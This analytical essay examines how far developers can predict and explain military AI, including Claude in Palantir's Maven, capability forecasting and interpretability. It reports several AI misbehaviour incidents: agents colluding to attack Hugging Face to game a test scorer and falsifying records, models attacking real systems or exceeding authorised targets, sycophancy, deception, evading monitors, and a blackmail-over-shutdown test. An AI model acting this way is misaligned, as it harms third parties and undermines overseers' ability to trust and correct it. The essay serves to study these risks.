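# How well AI developers can predict and understand the effects of their systems in military use

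## What does it mean to predict and understand a military AI system?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that used to need human perception or judgement, such as picking vehicles out of drone video, summarising intelligence reports or steering a weapon onto a target. Defence contractors built most of the older systems for a single purpose. Armed forces now also use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and respond to instructions with text and, increasingly, actions. The developers of these models, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, sell much the same technology to civilian customers. Commanders now act on the results, so it matters how well a developer can predict what its model will do in a war and explain afterwards what it did.

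Military uses of AI fall roughly into four groups. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. It may rank possible targets or forecast where a unit will run short of fuel. Target recognition is narrower: software labels objects in images or other sensor data, for example as "armoured vehicle". An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both use roughly this definition, and that weapons which meet it have been in service for decades, most of them with little or no AI. An error in such a weapon can reach the battlefield directly, whereas an error in a decision-support system reaches it only through a person. Cyber agents are language models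 that use software tools to carry out long tasks, such as searching a computer network for weaknesses to repair or exploit. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adds information operations and training simulations to the list.

### Written rules and trained models

Warships carry fast-firing guns, called close-in weapon systems, to defend against incoming missiles. According to Wood, these guns classify an object as a threat mainly by its speed and heading. Because an engineer wrote that rule down, anyone who reads it before a deployment can work out that, on this rule alone, a friendly jet flying fast enough towards the ship will count as a threat. If the gun later fires at the wrong thing, an investigator can find the threshold that the object crossed.

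A trained model contains no such line to look up. Its developer starts with a large collection of examples and an architecture, which is in effect a very long formula with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. At each step of training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the desired output is at first the next fragment of a real text. Later rounds of training favour replies that human raters or automatic checks score highly. At the end, the formula does the task, often very well, but the developer has only a file of numbers, none of which expresses a rule.

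The developer can therefore specify the training procedure in full and publish a document on how it would like the model to behave, yet still have no specification of what the finished model will do with every input. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a philosophical paper on explainable AI, contrasts machine-learning developers, who have limited influence on how their system solves a problem, with programmers who use more traditional methods. Wood observes that no training set covers every scenario from every angle in every kind of weather, so a deployed model will receive inputs that were not in its training data. Its response to those inputs follows from the numbers set in training rather than from a decision by anyone at the company.

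Conventional software comes with rules a person can read and reason about. For modern trained models, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), there is typically no formal theory that guarantees behaviour, and a small change in the input may change the output wildly. The paper also distinguishes trained models from deterministic software because nobody can test a model in all conditions. That contrast is easy to overstate, since nobody can test a large conventional program in all conditions either, and a model whose numbers no longer change is in principle deterministic too. (A chatbot's answers vary because the software around the model picks words partly by chance, which an engineer can switch off.) *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), on how armed forces judge whether a technology is ready for use, compares AI systems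 with machinery instead. Mechanical systems usually fail in ways that repeat, while an AI system's failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate.

### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR by Arthur Holland Michel (2020), treats predictability and understandability as separate properties of a military AI system. Predictability is how far someone can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions, and understandability is how far they can say why it did what it did. AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Holland Michel uses "black box" to mean a system whose inputs and outputs are known but whose internal process is hidden.

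A military AI system can be predictable without being understood, or the reverse. A handler can rely on a well-trained dog to fetch or guard, for example, even though nobody can inspect the process in its head. Wood (2026) bases his account of military AI on this comparison in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He notes that pet owners often trust an animal more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist understands its behavior far better. He argues that soldiers can likewise call an opaque AI system capable and reliable if it has worked as intended across a great many test conditions.

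That seems right, but a good record supports forecasts only for conditions like those in the record. When conditions in the field differ from those on the test range, which engineers call distribution shift, someone would need to know why the system worked to judge whether it will keep working. The comparison with dogs also fits language models less well, because a handler works with one dog for years, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and familiarity with the old version may not carry over to the new one. Wood himself had warned in 2024 that experience with a similar system is a poor substitute for experience with the one a soldier has.

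Holland Michel's example of the opposite case, a system that people understand but cannot predict, is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. Wood quotes this example and disputes it. Suppose the drone follows a simple rule, flying to the nearest unmapped opening and turning back at half battery. Its engineers could explain every turn after the flight but could not list the turns beforehand, because nobody knows the layout of the tunnels. Holland Michel called this operational unpredictability and said that all autonomous systems, even highly reliable ones, have some of it.

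Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and of even the simplest deterministic program. In his view, the question is whether someone can predict what the system will do given a particular input. This is a fair test of an engineer's work, and the definition of predictability above includes it in the words "in given conditions". It is less useful to a commander, who has to decide before he knows the conditions. A developer could answer a thousand what-if questions correctly and still leave the commander unable to say what will happen the next morning.

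Whether an AI system can be understood depends partly on who is trying to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Burrell's earlier point that opacity can lie in the system or in its user. An officer without mathematical training may not understand a mechanism that an engineer follows easily. In other systems, including most large language models, no human can fully say what the many interconnected layers mean or how they relate to the task. *Rethinking Technological Readiness* says that the internal logic of deep-learning models in general may be hidden even from their developers.

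### The predictability problem

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues examine predictability in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. They define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and they call the possible lack of it the predictability problem. They argue that designing, developing and deploying an AI system involves so many stages and choices that nobody can account for every source of error or every behaviour that may emerge. Even if designers could somehow remove every error, they argue, the system could still produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted, and impossible to foresee at the time of deployment.

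To illustrate the second step, suppose a recognition model correctly labels a lorry as a military vehicle. A planning tool then ranks the lorry high on a list of targets because someone asked for a ranking by military value. The lorry is parked beside a clinic. No component has malfunctioned, and a test that counted wrong labels would find no errors. Wood describes a similar case, in which a system reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of whether civilians are nearby.

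Taddeo and colleagues conclude that governments should assess teams of people and machines together, not just the software. They also propose keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, a rule safety regulators already know, with less risk tolerated for more important decisions. They concede that the rule would not be enough by itself.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study that benchmarks language models on military decisions, calls their outputs inherently unpredictable. This is too strong, and the study itself qualifies it by adding that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. If so, unpredictability is a matter of degree, and the degree depends a good deal on which part of a military system a forecast covers.

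### Claude, Maven and Central Command

A real system has more parts than the lorry example, and they come from different organisations. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform made by the American software company Palantir. It takes in intelligence reports and data from satellites, drones, radars and other sensors, and automatically picks out possible targets such as enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stocks. Soldiers approve any use of weapons, according to Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters.

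Maven began in 2017 as a project to label drone imagery. In 2024 a five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five US combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million and grew to $1.3 billion a year later, and Maven now has tens of thousands of users, according to Antena 3's *Pentagonul va folosi sistemul de inteligenţă artificială al Palantir ca sistem militar*, a Romanian report based on Bloomberg's. Within weeks of the start of the US war with Iran on 28 February 2026, news broke that the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, had made Maven a program of record, which secures its long-term use across the armed services. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming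 the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

When the war began, Maven contained the language model Claude. Anthropic was the developer, the firm that trained the model. Palantir was the integrator, the firm that builds a model into a military product, connects it to data and designs what appears on the screen. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, was the operator, whose staff used the finished system and chose what to strike. NDTV's *Software That Rained Death On Iran*, which relies in part on the *Washington Post*, reports that before the first attacks the software sifted satellite images and drone footage and prepared more than a thousand strike options. Claude put the collected data in context, compared it with historical patterns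 and gave commanders assessments that went beyond flagging an object or a place. People carried out the strikes. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* quotes a Central Command spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, who told Bloomberg that the military's AI tools help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster".

The latter article also says Palantir built Maven on top of Claude, which cannot be right, because Maven is several years older than Claude. The mistake matters to anyone trying to explain a system's error, because the software that labels objects in images and the language model that writes assessments are different components with different weaknesses. A wrong entry on a target list could come from either component, from old data, or from the person who typed the request.

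### Four levels at which a forecast can fail

A forecast about such a chain can cover the model's output, the behaviour of the product that contains the model, the military operation, or the strategic effect. An accurate forecast of one does not ensure an accurate forecast of the next.

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarize everything known about a weapons depot, and the summary leaves out the one report that the depot has moved. This is a failure in the model's output. A developer can run the model on thousands of document sets, count such omissions, and then forecast how often they will happen with similar documents.

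The effect of the omission depends on the product. An analyst may well notice it if the screen shows the original reports next to the summary, but probably won't if it shows only a single line and a map pin. The product can also go wrong when the model behaves exactly as it did in its developer's tests, for example because the integrator has connected it to an outdated database. UNIDIR says problems with the quality, availability and biases of data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes, including violations of international law. Maven's data came from more than 150 feeds, according to NDTV, and Anthropic had not trained Claude on what those feeds would carry that week.

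At the level of the operation, developers have to predict what people will do with the system under pressure. NDTV reports that Maven cuts the time needed to identify a target from several hours to under a minute. Armies buy the system to save that time, but the saving also removes most of an officer's chance to notice the missing report. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, makes officers still less likely to catch the error. At any given error rate, more strikes also mean more mistakes. The United States carried out about 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of the war, according to NDTV. If one target in a hundred had been wrong, a rate chosen here only for illustration, about nine of those strikes would have hit the wrong target. The strike that killed children at a girls' school in Minab was a failure at the level of the operation,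 whatever part software played in it.

Strategic effects depend on people outside the chain. An enemy government may take a mistaken strike for a deliberate one and retaliate, or a neutral state may close its airspace. Tests of a model can't capture either reaction, because both depend on what foreign leaders believe happened. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, another UNIDIR study, therefore looks to confidence-building measures, through which states reassure one another about their intentions. Developers have begun to study strategic effects too. A February 2026 paper from OpenAI, also titled *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), examines how AI may affect deterrence, national resources and the ability of states to understand and adapt to a changing strategic environment. It draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. Interviews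 are a sensible way to study the subject, but they provide informed opinion, and nobody can calculate from them how often a given model will help to start or widen a war.

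## What can developers predict about a model before they release it?

Developers can forecast some properties of a model very well, and their most accurate forecast is of a single number, the loss. For a language model, this is the average error in predicting the next fragment of a text. It is high when the model gives the real next fragment a low probability. Loss falls as the developer spends more compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training, and it falls so regularly that researchers describe it with a formula, called a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

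$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with compute C. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody could guess every next word of a text, however well they knew the language. More compute reduces the term aC^b, where a sets the term's size and b, a negative number, sets how fast it shrinks. If b were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the term by about 11 per cent, and ten thousand times the compute would cut it by about 37 per cent.

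A developer can forecast the loss of a much larger model by training several small models, plotting their losses against their compute, and fitting a curve to the points. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using models trained in the same way with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

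### From average error to particular abilities

The loss is of little use to a commander who wants to know whether the model can tell that two intelligence reports describe the same convoy, because it averages that skill with cooking, contract law and everything else people write about. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain that this average can change smoothly while a single skill jumps, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day.

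Their clearest example is arithmetic in GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion got them right 8 per cent of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, 80 per cent. Anyone extrapolating from the small versions would have predicted that the larger ones would also score close to zero.

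With GPT-4, OpenAI did forecast one ability, the writing of short computer programs. It used a set of problems called HumanEval and measured the pass rate, which is how often the model's program works. The forecast again relied on a power of compute:

$$-E_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to smaller models. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. Most were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

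OpenAI could use this method only on problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because zero has no logarithm. It could forecast how much GPT-4 would improve at things small models could already do occasionally, but the calculation would have excluded any ability the small models lacked altogether. Trends can also reverse as models grow. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had become worse with size, but GPT-4 did better.

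Scores on multiple-choice exams are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong answers. A model gets a question right if it rates the right answer above each wrong one, so a forecaster needs to predict how extra compute will change the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

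Even perfect forecasts of test scores would miss abilities that nobody thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model can have areas of competence that stay unknown until someone happens to type the right input. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players soon found they could get it to discuss any subject. A military product that summarises reports probably also has many unused abilities.

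For dangerous abilities, a coarser forecast can still be valuable. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on the unreleased model GPT-6 Astra and delayed its release to add safety testing. It had determined that Astra's skill at cyberattacks could reach "Critical", a threshold in its risk rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The forecast was right and gave OpenAI some weeks to prepare. But it was a yes-or-no judgement about a model already in development, which is much easier than forecasting what the next model will be able to do.

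### Rehearsing a release

A model's conduct, as distinct from what it can do, is how it behaves when its instructions leave it a choice, such as whether it flatters the user or reports its own mistakes. Developers have no scaling law for conduct like those used for GPT-4, but they have found a practical substitute.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) take conversations that people have had with an older model and have the new model write the next reply. They measure the share of these replies that show some undesired behaviour and use it directly as a forecast of how often the behaviour will occur after release. Later they measure the same share in real conversations to check the forecast.

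Williams and colleagues looked at the kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 whose frequency in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Their simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time, while a forecast based on deliberately challenging prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This is progress, and it suggests that developers learn more about a model's everyday behaviour from ordinary requests than from hard ones. But predicting direction is a modest goal, because a developer who knows that a fault will become more common still doesn't know which users it will harm.

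The method is hardest to apply to an agent that uses tools, because the agent's behaviour depends on the files, connected services and networks it finds, which an old conversation doesn't contain. Rare behaviour is also hard to predict. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), counting how often a behaviour occurs has limited resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. However, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated some risks to as many as a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

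The forecast also holds only for people whose requests resemble the old ones. OpenAI examined this on its alignment blog by testing whether outsiders could make the same forecasts without its private records. It took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models rewrite the last reply in each. It then graded the new replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those in at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. The public conversations were informative about the real rates, but OpenAI warns that older ones may miss failures that occur in current private use. That warning applies more strongly to an intelligence staff, whose requests look little like the public's and may never reach the developer.

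### Four surprises in conduct

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised collection of examples, can change a model in ways researchers do not expect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user was not told about. The resulting model wrote unsafe code, as expected, but it also gave malicious or deceptive answers about a fifth of the time when asked a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this wider effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the examples instead showed someone requesting unsafe code for a security class.

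In a later study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was broad but varied from one question to another. They could partly predict how models would score after the narrow fine-tuning from the models' internal activity as they read each question beforehand. They describe these activity patterns only as potential signals. If the result holds up, developers might one day be able to screen a planned fine-tuning for misalignment before running it.

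OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had unexpected effects without such unusual training material. The company expected a fairly subtle improvement. Instead, the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, as OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

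The update had done well in tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the measured results and released it. None of the release tests measured flattery, although OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem either, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the flattery, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had given a thumbs-up.

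In July 2026, AI agents behaved unexpectedly while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without access to the internet or the other agents. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research later found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

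The agents' apparent purpose was as unexpected as their number. The investigators concluded that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Cotra already had OpenAI's first public account when she began the inquiry, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she had got badly wrong, including the scale of the incident and the assumption that the agents were after the answers. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, and were trying to get round a check in the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not make that check.

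In hindsight, the contributing factors look familiar. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. OpenAI also believes that the effects of training agents to cooperate on shared tasks had carried over to agents meant to work alone.

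OpenAI could also have avoided some of the surprise by passing on and acting on what its own staff had seen. One of its teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what had been happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

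The independent account is limited because its three investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI, focused on a single week of activity and did not check the company's own report. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. This makes an agent's behaviour harder to explain afterwards, since any explanation starts from those records.

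After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had gained access to real systems, at three organisations. Anthropic had expected a sealed simulation and had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment had left a connection open. Claude mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

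The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected it, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases and considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That assessment seems fair for most of the runs, but less convincing for the four in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company's systems.

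Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a trial of a few thousand runs could easily have found nothing. Four of the six came from a single scenario, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere. There were also cases besides OpenAI's and Anthropic's. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already recorded 44 cases in which a large developer's agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated their results.

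### When tests gave warning

Test results sometimes lead a developer to withhold a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks testers had authorised.

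The same model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain's colleagues call the older fault "model laziness", and that she considers it hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. OpenAI does not yet know why the newer model got worse. It plans to investigate, and to use the same base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company could thus predict bad conduct well enough to cancel a release without knowing what caused it. Nobody will learn whether the prediction was accurate, because the model will not be used and there will be no record of its conduct to check.

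The main public forecast for a released model is its system card, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, rates the model Critical for cyber ability but reports that it behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

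The UK government's AI Security Institute got a very different result in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, it did so after testers had explicitly told it that the targets were out of bounds. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

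Both results can be true. OpenAI counted misbehaviour in ordinary programming work, and the institute counted it where an attack was a tempting way to finish the job. A model can improve in the first setting and get worse in the second, so neither figure is Astra's overall rate of misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card on the forum LessWrong, bluntly rejects any general claim about alignment that rests on counts from mundane tasks. That objection is sound, but the counts are still useful to a company that wants the model for those tasks.

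A deeper problem for system cards is that models can recognize tests. The AI news site Transformer notes that Astra is markedly aware of being evaluated, and raises the worry that it behaves well in order to pass. OpenAI disclosed that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Astra can also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to sabotage a task. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that tell the model to hide. Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that reveal a test, which is one reason to trust forecasts made this way more than those based on contrived prompts, but it helps less with agents, where forecasts are most needed.

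### Civilian surprises and military versions

None of these surprises happened in a war, and the circumstances were unusual. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, running with reduced safeguards on tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in that test fell more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. The laboratory figures therefore don't measure the failure rate of the product a defence ministry is buying.

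The hundredfold difference is just as much a reason to doubt reassuring results. If instructions and surrounding software matter that much, good behaviour in ChatGPT is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a military product, where an integrator has replaced both. The safest assumption is that a military version can fail in the same ways as civilian versions have, at rates nobody knows until someone measures them in the new setting.

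How much a surprise matters depends on how the model is used. Cyber operations are the use closest to the tests of July 2026. A military cyber agent would also have orders to break into systems, some perhaps impossible to enter, and its operators would presumably want some civilian safeguards off because they block attacks. An agent that went beyond its authorised targets could then strike a bank or a neutral country's hospital instead of an AI company. Better isolation would solve only part of the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and an agent on a real operation has to leave them anyway.

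For decision support, the GPT-4o update is the more worrying precedent. An officer who already suspects that a building is a command post may ask a model to assess the evidence, and a sycophantic model will tend to agree with him. He would have little reason to complain about a well-written summary that supports his view, so measuring user satisfaction would miss the fault, as it did with ChatGPT.

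Anthropic's incidents point to a problem peculiar to armed forces, which rehearse constantly and try to make their exercises realistic. Claude attacked real systems because it believed, from a source it had reason to trust, that they were part of a simulation. A model used in both exercises and operations could also mistake an operation for an exercise, or an exercise for an operation. Fine-tuning on military material adds another risk, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's answers on subjects the training didn't cover. A team that fine-tunes a model to identify vehicles or draft strike plans would need to test it again on everything else it might be asked, with the instructions, tools and data it will have in service.

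## Can developers explain why a model acts as it does, and must they?

Developers often don't know why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra without knowing why it behaved worse than its predecessor. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produces one word rather than another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Interpretability research, which tries to explain such behaviour from a model's internal workings, has advanced a good deal since then but still explains only fragments of what a model does.

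### From numbers to concepts

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, recalculates them in a series of stages called layers, and converts the final list into a score for every possible next word. Researchers call the intermediate numbers "activations". They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The developer can record all the activations, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they are hard to decode, much like brain activity.

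Researchers made early progress with image models. According to Amodei, they found single units that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and worked out that the car unit checked for wheels in the lower part of the object. In language models, most units responded to many unrelated things, because a model represents more concepts than it has units. A technique called a sparse autoencoder can often separate these concepts. It learns to reconstruct the units' activations from a large collection of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of these patterns, which researchers call features, match something a person can name. Anthropic found one feature for hedging or hesitation and another for genres of music that express discontent.

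A feature may be active whenever a text mentions a bridge and still have no influence on what the model writes. To test whether it has any, researchers strengthen or weaken the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which, together with one for "capital", activates one for Austin.

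Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But it believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them. It had traced only a few chains like the one from Dallas to Austin by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such chains.

### Reading what a model could say

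Gurnee and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, looked for a narrower set of patterns in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted the ones a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from this average:

$$J_k = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial a_{k,t}} \quad (s \ge t)$$

Here a is the list of activations at layer k for the word at position t in a text, and z is the list at the final layer for the word at position s, which is the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much a slight change in a would alter z. The average runs over word positions and a thousand sample texts, which filters out effects specific to one text. To read a model's activations, a researcher multiplies them by J and converts the result into word scores, as the model does in its last step.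 This gives a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The researchers then tested whether these patterns cause the model's answers or merely accompany them. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8 without writing "spider", but the lens shows the word partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, also describes replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The same swap changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

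In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split Claude's pattern for a concept into the part the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. Yet when they asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, swapping the readable part for another concept's put that concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent.

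This is strong evidence that the lens shows something that matters, but the patterns it makes readable never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations. When the researchers removed those patterns, Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether texts were positive or negative, and picked facts out of passages about as well as before. But its reasoning over several steps collapsed, and its summaries became worse than those of a much smaller model.

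The lens may therefore be more useful for some military tasks than for others. It should partly show how a model weighs conflicting reports when writing an assessment, but it may miss most of the activity a model uses to sort thousands of intercepted messages into hostile and harmless.

Interpretability research has cast doubt on one reassuring test result. Anthropic built a scenario in which Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails the executive in this test. But the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" in the model's internal activity before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had probably depended in part on recognising that the scenario was a test.

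Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would reveal every dangerous plan. It can miss a concept that has no one-word name, and it might not detect a harmful habit that training has reinforced often enough. They also do not know what determines which concepts enter the readable set. They studied only Anthropic's models, but Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public.

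In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, describe another approach, which turns a model's activations into sentences that anyone can read. They gave the method to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the faulty model's training data. The sentences can be fluent but false, and the researchers checked them by independent means when they audited other models.

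Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. The tools of 2026 are much better than those he described, but Gurnee and colleagues still call theirs only a useful addition to other methods. A developer can now sometimes show why a model gave a particular answer, but can't yet examine a model and list the ways it will fail.

### Written reasoning as evidence

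For a long problem, a model's chain of thought is partly a record of what caused its answer. The model can take only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

A model can take several steps within a single pass that never appear in its text. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The copy contained no arithmetic, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the blackmail test, signs of suspicion also appeared before Claude had written anything. According to OpenAI, written reasoning became an even weaker guide with GPT-6 Astra.

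A written plan to exceed orders is therefore important evidence for an investigator, but not finding one proves little. The text is least informative about quick judgements, such as labelling a message, because the model can make them without writing anything down.

### The case for doing without explanation

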